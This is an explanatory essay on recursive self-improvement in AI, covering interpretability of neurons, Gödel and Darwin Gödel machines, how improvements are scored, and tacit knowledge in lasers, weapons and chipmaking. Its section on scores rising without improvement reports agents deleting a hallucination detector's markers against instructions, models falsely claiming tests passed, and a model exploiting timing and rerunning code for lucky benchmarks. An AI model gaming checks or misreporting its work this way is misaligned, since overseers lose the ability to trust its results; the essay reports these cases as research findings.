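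A more basic objection is that an AI may not be easy to edit just because it is made of code. Physically, changing the contents of a memory chip is not obviously simpler than changing the connections in a brain. Programmers find it simple because they have spent decades building layers of abstraction on top of the hardware. A programmer can write "sort this list" in a modern language, and other programs translate that into millions of electrical events. Most existing programs are also much simpler than the minds of the people who edit them. An advanced AI might be about as complicated as its editor, with no convenient language for describing its thoughts. Current software would then be a poor guide to how easily such an AI could modify itself.

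The objection applies more to the weights of a present-day AI system than to its harness and training code. Those two are ordinary programs, with the layers of abstraction that programmers rely on, so an AI system that programs well can edit them. The weights have no such layers. A system with access to the file could overwrite any weight, a power living people lack over their own brains, but it would not know what to write. Knowing the training recipe would not be enough, just as a scientist may know a lot about how genes and schooling shape a child without knowing how to make a particular change in an adult brain.

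Yudkowsky's contrast between people and AI systems still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. A developer or an AI system can copy a model, change a setting in the training recipe, train the copy and see what happens. People can't do this with brains. An AI system may therefore be able to improve its successors by changing the process that produces the weights, even if it can't edit the weights intelligently.

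### What a model would find in its own weights

If a present-day model opened the file containing its weights, it would see billions of numbers with no variable names or comments. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea (2026)*, a blog post that is largely a conversation with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, contrasts this with a programmer's view of a program, whose structure reflects what the designer intended. The file would also be far too long for the model to read. Even at one token per weight, a model with 32 billion weights would fill a million-token context window (the text a model can take in at once) 32,000 times.

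This is a practical problem, but *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* argues that it is also one of principle. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. The paper concludes by analogy that a system can never fully see itself from outside, and that people will therefore always have to supply the missing perspective.

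Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a system can build a better successor without proving everything about itself. Human engineers build AI systems without complete knowledge of their own brains. An AI system can also study itself from the outside, by having one copy examine another copy's weights and behavior as a human researcher would.

Researchers study a neural network by writing programs that run it on many inputs, record what its parts do, and switch some of them off to see what changes, instead of reading the weights one by one. An AI system that can program could use the same tools on its own weights, so what it could find out depends on how much interpretability tools can reveal.

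### What researchers could explain by late 2026

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network's individual neurons, its basic calculating units, have meanings that people can understand. Each neuron in a language model becomes more or less active depending on the text, then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the running calculation that later layers use. If each neuron had one recognizable function, researchers could hope to read a network a little like a program. But in early studies, many neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

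Most researchers came to explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. On this view, researchers have to train a second model to separate the concepts, then study that model instead of the original. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

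In an essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the neurons of the open language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Roughly 90% of the cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many functions that seemed unrelated were connected by their history in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what one counts as a single function.

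These results are still far better than earlier ones. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and changes to the networks each account for part of the improvement. In the image model that researchers first studied, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. Engineers had introduced such changes to help deep layers learn, and the better design happened to make the network easier to understand afterwards.

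*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, supports parts of the essay's argument with experiments. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the relevant layers of another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Their use of agents shows that AI systems can already do some of the work of explaining how a network operates.

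Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to respond to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

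Researchers can use this knowledge to change what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on one test of grammar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to steer models about as well as methods that need additional training do. They also tested several ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone looking only at the model's answers would have missed.

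Much less is known about how the neurons work together. Qwen3-32B has more than a million of them, and describing each one would not explain how the model writes a program. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. By this measure, larger models are harder to explain even though they use a smaller share of their neurons.

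According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. His figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because one can identify what most neurons do individually and still understand very little of what they do together. How far the results apply to the leading companies' models is also uncertain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot test the methods on architectures that companies keep secret, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

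These findings make it more plausible that an AI system could modify itself by finding the neurons behind a particular fault and correcting it without retraining the whole model. That would be closer to a mechanic's work than a designer's. Steering a model towards a behavior it already has is much easier than giving it a new ability, and the studies of neurons offer little evidence that anyone can add abilities by editing weights directly. A better understanding of the mechanism could still help a designer by showing why one recipe works better than another, which would reduce the number of failed trials.

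### A proposed threshold for introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that an AI system can sustain recursive self-improvement without human intervention only if it is capable of introspection. They define introspection as simulating its own operations well enough to find and correct its faults. They base this on von Neumann's threshold of complexity, replacing his self-copying machine with a program that simulates itself.

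Such a program is possible because of a theorem that the mathematician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Take any computable rule f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always gives an answer. The theorem guarantees that there is some program e that behaves in exactly the same way as f(e). If the rule produces a program that prints the original text, then e is a program that prints its own text, which programmers call a quine. Zhang and colleagues choose a rule with three steps:

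1. Simulate the program for at most T steps.
2. Score its behavior.
3. Output a modified version of the program.

The theorem then yields a program that does all this to itself and produces a successor. The limit T is necessary because a simulation without one might never finish. This construction is another reason to reject the argument from Gödel, since it shows that a program can have and use a complete description of itself.

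The paper proves that a program of this kind can reach every possible program through some series of modifications, including changes to the part that makes the modifications. No part of the program, not even a safety rule, is therefore permanently protected from change. But the proof works by counting through all possible texts in order, and most are useless. A text only 1,000 bits long could take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps to reach. The result gives no reason to expect the program to find improvements, and the paper separately proves that no general procedure can always recognize one.

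Their case for a threshold depends on a second theorem, about systems that can make any change they choose to any part of themselves and keep this ability afterwards. Suppose such a system makes an edit that changes nothing. It still has to output its own complete text, so it must have a complete description of itself. Like von Neumann's machine, it can't contain a full copy of itself, so it must store a description of the rest of itself and have machinery to expand it.

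The theorem assumes that nothing outside the system supplies any of its code, which is not true of real AI systems. A model's weights are stored in a file, and an agent with access to that file can copy it with a single command, without having any description of it. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its own code or weights does not need the special structure, but they say its self-modification is then not autonomous. This is much stricter than defining autonomy as the absence of human help. An agent that copied its weights, trained the copy and deployed it without asking anyone would not meet their definition, although most people would call that agent autonomous.

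A system can also build a better successor without being able to make every possible change. The breeder and the Darwin Godel Machine both get improvements by making limited kinds of changes and selecting among the results. Zhang and colleagues place blind changes below their threshold, in the range where von Neumann expected each generation to be worse than the last. But biological evolution produced human intelligence through undirected mutations and selection. So the theorem supports a claim about one special type of program, while the broader claim that AI systems without introspection will stop improving remains a conjecture.

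The evidence from current models fits the conjecture but does little to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning incomplete and unreliable self-knowledge. In one experiment they cite, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on examples of that behavior. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no sign of such privileged access. Other researchers found that models can describe habits they acquired in training, such as a tendency to take risks, but can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

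Zhang and colleagues link these weaknesses to the tendency of current self-improvement loops to stall, sometimes after only a few rounds. A loop can also stall because the system has no reliable way to score its own work, or because repeated training on its own output has made its data less varied. They acknowledge that this loss of variety would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

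An AI system can also predict its own behavior without introspection. If it has access to its weights and enough compute, it can run a copy of itself on any input and observe the result. This simulates the system more faithfully than a person can simulate their own mind by thinking about it, and it requires no understanding of how the system works.

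## How a machine can tell that a change is an improvement

A system that can run an altered copy of itself can observe what the copy does, but it also needs a way to judge whether the copy is better. Without one, it would keep harmful changes as readily as useful ones, however well it understood its own design. An improvement signal is whatever the system uses to make this judgment, such as a proof, a test score, or an evaluation by a person or another model.

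### Proof

Proof is the strictest signal. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out in detail, requires it before every change to its own code. The machine starts with an ordinary, probably poor, method of dealing with its surroundings and a separate routine that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and the costs and rewards of its actions. Its goal is to maximize its utility u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

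u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a proof line by line. Every line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has observed about its own state.
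2. A small program can also write a candidate rewrite, which is new code to replace some or all of the machine's software.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof states that u is higher if it switches to the rewrite now than if it keeps its current code and goes on searching.
4. If so, it runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

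The third step compares switching now with continuing the search, which would include finding any better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting is not worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms. The machine can prove this without calculating either utility. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of one of its routines will make up for the few resources the change uses, whatever the exact rewards are.

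Because of Gödel's theorem, some useful changes can't be proved useful, and the machine has to ignore them. It could still make other changes, but the search for their proofs might take too long. The searcher gives each small program time in proportion to its probability, which falls steeply with the program's length. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If that program takes 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take about 10³³ steps, or some 30 million years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the first proof.

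To prove that a new training recipe will produce a better coding agent, a machine would need axioms from which it could deduce how training affects behavior and what tasks the agent will meet. Nobody has such axioms, and better theorem provers would not supply them, though they could shorten the search for a proof. Even a simple change can have effects that are hard to deduce. For example, a test-running tool designed for a different setup may confuse a coding agent, even though such a tool seems bound to help.

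According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine remained elusive. Later systems that borrow the name test whether a change is an improvement instead of proving it. Proof is still practical for narrower claims, such as that a faster program always gives the same output as the slower one it replaces.

### Test scores

The best-known of these later systems is the one that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built around coding tests. Each round of its loop has five steps:

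1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from the archive of agents. It favors agents that have high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The outer program tries the child on ten tasks and discards it if it has lost the ability to edit code.
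5. The outer program tests promising children on more tasks, up to 200 for the best ones, and records their scores for later rounds.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to replace a piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The changes also raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, which had played no part in the run, from 19% to 59.5%. These were strong results in 2025, but by mid-2026 the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on SWE-bench.

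Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A process that kept only improvements would have discarded them and never reached the final agent. So even a test that accurately measures the right ability can be a poor predictor of which version will lead to the best successors.

Several successors to the system address this problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its descendants, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the original Gödel machine's ideal. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mendel Gödel Machine compares how agents from different branches handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide changes. Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which their predecessor could do only in part.

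### Whether the improver gets better

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains are in coding. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress tapered off sooner, so letting the improver change during the run helped. But the two runs produced different agents to improve, so this was not a swap test. By the standard of Chen, Zhu and Zheng, it does not show that the later improvers were better than the first.

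The few swap tests have given mixed results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe one of a system called MetaRSI, in which an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system's score, while the original improver added 4.9 points to an identical copy on the same budget. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a less clear result with AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an agent for AI research. In eight days, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat the company's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, on four outside benchmarks.

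The researchers then tested whether an agent from the middle of this run was also a better improver than the company's agent. Each drove three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were almost identical, 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the company's. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the company's, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

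*SelfSearch* (2026) compares full runs of another system, in which the improver changes along with the agent, with runs in which the original agent makes every change. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the final success rate by only 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another, so updating the improver evidently contributed little in that system.

These experiments suggest that recursive self-improvement takes much more computation to measure than ordinary improvement does. A coding test can score an agent after one set of tasks, but to score an improver, researchers have to let it produce a series of successors, test those, and repeat the process often enough to average out luck. Srikanth and colleagues considered a conclusive test too expensive to run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine approximates such a test with less computation by judging an agent by its descendants.

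### Two results with the score fixed in advance

AI systems are already very good at improving some things when people choose how to score the results. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

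This task has an excellent signal because a program can measure speed automatically and the checks catch code that is fast but wrong. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading the speedup as a speedup of real training. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative.

The other experiment was a problem in safety research: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

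share closed = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible" score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60 and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has closed half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and closed 23% of the gap. Agents running Claude then closed 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that there were nine agents, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a scoring server.

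The effort was not equal, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total. They also used small models, with about half a billion weights in the teacher and four billion in the student. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic deploys. The score therefore showed that the agents had found a very good method for the test setting, but not that they had solved the general problem.

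The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. In its technical report, Anthropic concludes that designing evaluations that agents can safely optimize is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

### Verdicts by people and models

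Many qualities have no automatic test, such as whether an explanation is clear or an experiment is worth running, so the signal has to come from someone's judgment. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow, and human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI systems were writing most of the code. People also judge by what they can see, so someone who reads a report of an experiment may not notice that the code did something different. Even first-hand experience can mislead them, as when developers overestimate how much AI tools speed up their work.

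A model can judge quickly and cheaply. Chen, Wang and Qu report that in early tests, models used as judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but tended to favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own writing.

In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit, an AI assistant and a person separately recorded what 30 of the studies had done. A third reader, who did not know which record was whose, settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. The assistant also overstated how many of the sampled studies ran a final test on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes. It put the figure at 66%, while the corrected figure was 41%.

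Systems that judge their own work can stop making progress. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, which Chen, Wang and Qu describe, models criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them adding new information again.

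A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this as a formula:

apparent gain = true gain + λ × (rise in the first judge's bias)

where λ measures how much of the first judge's bias the second one shares. Suppose that a system learns to write longer answers, which raises its score from the first judge by ten points without making the answers any better. A second judge with half the same preference for length (λ = 0.5) would still report a gain of five points. This can happen even between judges from different companies. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same, and judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

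*SpecForge* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes its own tests but is scored by running them, not by its own opinion of its work. The paper argues that occasional feedback from running code is a better target than plentiful feedback from a model's judgment. If so, AI systems should improve more easily at programming than at work whose results no program can check.

### How a score can rise without an improvement

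A altered system can score higher than the original by luck alone. Suppose a process tests an original system and 99 altered versions, and each has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Each should score about 50, with a typical error of five points, but the highest of the 100 scores will be about 62 or 63. Choosing the highest scorer would appear to give a gain of about 12 points, although no version is better than the original.

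Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that such a process would accept about four of the 99 useless changes if the errors are independent. AIDE² accepted seven out of 99, and two further runs accepted two and four, so the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. AIDE²'s results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because it did not use those benchmarks to choose the changes.

A process can also raise the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in coding agents. With very long inputs, the underlying model sometimes falsely reported using its tools, for example by writing that it had run tests and they had all passed.

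To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitation, and then up to another for using real tools every time it called the model. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two changes. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then found no markers and recorded no imitation, although the model could still invent test results.

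Another agent in the same run had made real progress on the fault, for example by deleting invented tool output from the text, but it scored only 1.67. Selecting by score alone would have favored the agent that had disabled the detector. The researchers found the problem by reading the changes. They had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, and gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

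Similar behavior has turned up in more capable systems. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that the model exploited the timing in a test of training speed. The model also ran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement. A better clock would not prevent this second trick, which relies on chance rather than on manipulating the clock.

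A process that selects for higher scores does not always increase gaming. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then checked whether the gains held up in real training code. The original agent gamed the speed measurement in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, although the process had never selected for honesty on this task. In another case, the final agent found and repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test failed. The researchers had chosen agents by their results on data the agents could not see, which makes it harder for agents to raise their scores through tricks.

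### Whether every loop replaces human judgment

Chen, Wang and Qu conclude from their survey that every self-improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and that the quality of this substitute sets the limit on how much the loop can improve a system. In support, they rank signals by reliability, with formal proof first, followed by running code, trained judges and a model's own confidence. The systems with the most impressive improvements tend to use signals near the top of this ranking, though Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern and do not claim to have measured it.

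A system can choose which changes to keep without scoring them on tasks. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent looks for limitations in its own code, builds several separate improvements from the same starting version, and combines the ones that seem sound and compatible. Simple automatic checks make sure that the result runs. The final agent solved 73.3% of SWE-bench tasks, even though no task scores had guided the choice of changes. Because the process still relied on judgments about the code, this result supports the claim that a loop needs some way of choosing changes. It also shows that the choice does not have to depend on testing the finished product.

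It is less clear that the signal always replaces human judgment. When people review every change, they are still doing the judging. When a clock times a program, it measures the speed directly rather than approximating a person's opinion of it. In such cases, people use their judgment to choose what to measure, and the measurement is better than any judgment they could make themselves.

A process can do better than the signal that guides it, so the signal's quality is not a strict ceiling. In Anthropic's safety experiment, student models learned from a weaker teacher model and outperformed it. Repetition can also make up for random errors. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 verdicts will be right about 98% of the time. A bias shared by all the verdicts is more serious, because a judge that always favors longer answers will make the same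 mistake all 101 times. Even a perfect signal does not supply good changes to choose from, just as a proof checker can recognize a correct proof without being able to find one.

Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge another limit, that a signal can rank changes only after somebody has chosen a goal. A process could have an accurate signal and never game it, but still get better at something no longer worth doing. Whether AI systems can choose research goals well is a separate question that needs more open-ended tests.

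Improvement is hardest to judge when a system revises its own standard. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that broad self-improvement may require the evaluator to improve too, and that repetition alone provides no criterion for improving it. Among the 90 self-improvement studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's main analysis, 14 describe systems that changed their own evaluator, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those report no fixed outside standard for the changes. Without one, scores could rise simply because the grading had become easier. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, guards against this by checking each new grader against fixed correct answers or labels supplied by people.

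## Engineering knowledge that is not written down

A system that could recognize a better successor would still have to make one, and some of the skills this takes are not in any document. They depend on tacit knowledge, which people use in skilled work but have not put into words, or cannot. AI research involves some tacit knowledge, but the classic studies of it come from physical engineering. Physical engineering matters here because every successor runs on chips that somebody has to manufacture. If machines could learn only what people have written down, they could not take over chip manufacturing.

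The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who worked in mid-twentieth-century Britain. His best-known statement of the idea is that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013). The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most riders can't explain how they keep their balance, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. Polanyi also had a political purpose. He feared that governments would take control of science, and he argued that knowledge so personal could never belong to a state. Later researchers were more interested in how such knowledge passes between people and why it sometimes doesn't.

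### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied this question since the early 1970s. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of knowledge that earlier authors had treated as one:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but have not described. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize what the learner needs to know.
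- Somatic tacit knowledge is what people's bodies can do without their being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks they cannot do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that someone might one day find a scientific explanation of social life. He gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and remain acceptable. That judgement depends on what people expect of bread, which cannot be learned by measuring the dough.

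The three kinds usually occur together, and they seem alike to a learner, who must in each case spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. When someone fails to learn a skill, it can therefore be hard to tell which kind was missing. The difference matters a great deal for machines, which might acquire one kind easily and another hardly at all.

### Laboratories that could not copy a laser

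In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) examined how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists at length, and later interviewed those at the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

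Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and they failed both times.

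One reason was secrecy. Scientists who saw each other as competitors answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so the visitor missed whatever he did not know to ask about. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors did something, but never enough to let anyone else do it.

Even willing teachers left things out, because they did not know which details mattered. The Canadians once realized that another laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. In another case, the laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that they had to be very precise. One laboratory found them impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory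 used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Much of the missing knowledge was therefore relational, as Collins later concluded. Once somebody had noticed that banister rail would do, they could pass this on in one sentence. He also acknowledged that the laser was an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was new and physicists were not yet routinely trained in its skills. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and even part numbers, though an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning its authors. The study is good evidence that laboratories could not copy the laser from the early publications alone, but much weaker evidence that no publication could have been enough.

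The delay can be much longer. Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, but Western laboratories could not repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of this delay to tacit knowledge that the Russians had not passed on.

### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

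Skills that pass only from person to person can also die out. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The paper argues that the physics would survive in textbooks, but that if all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the last experienced designers would die without having trained anyone. People who wanted the weapons again would then have to go through something like the original invention.

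In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives three kinds of evidence for this view: the history of the first atomic bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. In the 1940s, physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the raw material. But the Los Alamos laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

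Half a century later, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they insisted in the interviews that they still needed human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. According to Dennis, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

The evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, reports that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the original. But the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry in a country devastated by war, which could account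 for much of the time even if the written description had been complete.

Dennis offers a case with fewer such complications. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. However, they had deliberately chosen designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so even this case does not isolate the effect of missing experience.

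MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their claim in three ways. Anyone starting again would have information from earlier programs about how hard the task is, could draw on skills from related industries, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a weapons program, but would make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

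### A design from open sources

One experiment seems to contradict the studies of lasers and weapons. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources, to find out whether a country without access to secrets could do the same. A third joined in 1965. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes this Nth Country Experiment. The physicists and their supervising committee could communicate only in writing, because the laboratory feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal something. After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a complete design. James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, later told them that it would have worked, and told officials that the experiment was a success.

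Unlike the original designers, the physicists knew that such a weapon was possible and could read two decades of published research in related fields. They were also unusually able, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) questions whether the design was any good. He points out that government censors removed the passages that would settle the matter. In what remains, two reviewers at the laboratory judged that the physicists were too confident in their predictions. He concluded that "we have no evidence that it was a success". The documents released in 2025 weaken this conclusion because they include officials' statements that the design was workable, but the technical grounds for those statements are still secret.

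Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. Wellerstein notes that the physicists did not build a bomb, and their plan assumed that the country already had specialized factories and laboratories. The experiment is consistent with the history of the Soviet and British programs if a newcomer can sometimes design a bomb from publications but needs skills learned mainly through practice to produce one.

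### Why a chip factory is hard to copy

Designing and building are also separate activities in the chip industry, often done by separate companies. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, the writer Dan Wang uses a kitchen to describe three forms of technology. Pots and stoves are tools, recipes are explicit instructions, and the third form is process knowledge, which is hard to write down. A chip factory has some of the most expensive tools in the world and a recipe with many hundreds of steps, but its engineers also need process knowledge to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A slight change in temperature, vibration or surface cleanliness can ruin a chip, and the fault may show up only weeks later.

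Intel found it hard to copy even its own factories. Its engineers used to adapt the manufacturing process at each new site, and with one generation of chips a new factory took about a year to match the yield of an existing one. The company responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. An Intel speaker explains in STVP's recorded talk *Copy Exactly* (2024) that every factory now has the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint, tiles and air conditioning. Many engineers dislike the policy because they want to adjust the settings for their own factory.

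Probably no one at Intel thought the paint affected the chips, but copying everything means that no one has to know which details matter. A laboratory that had copied a working TEA laser this thoroughly, down to the transformer, would have been less likely to miss something important. However, only someone with full access to a working factory can use this method.

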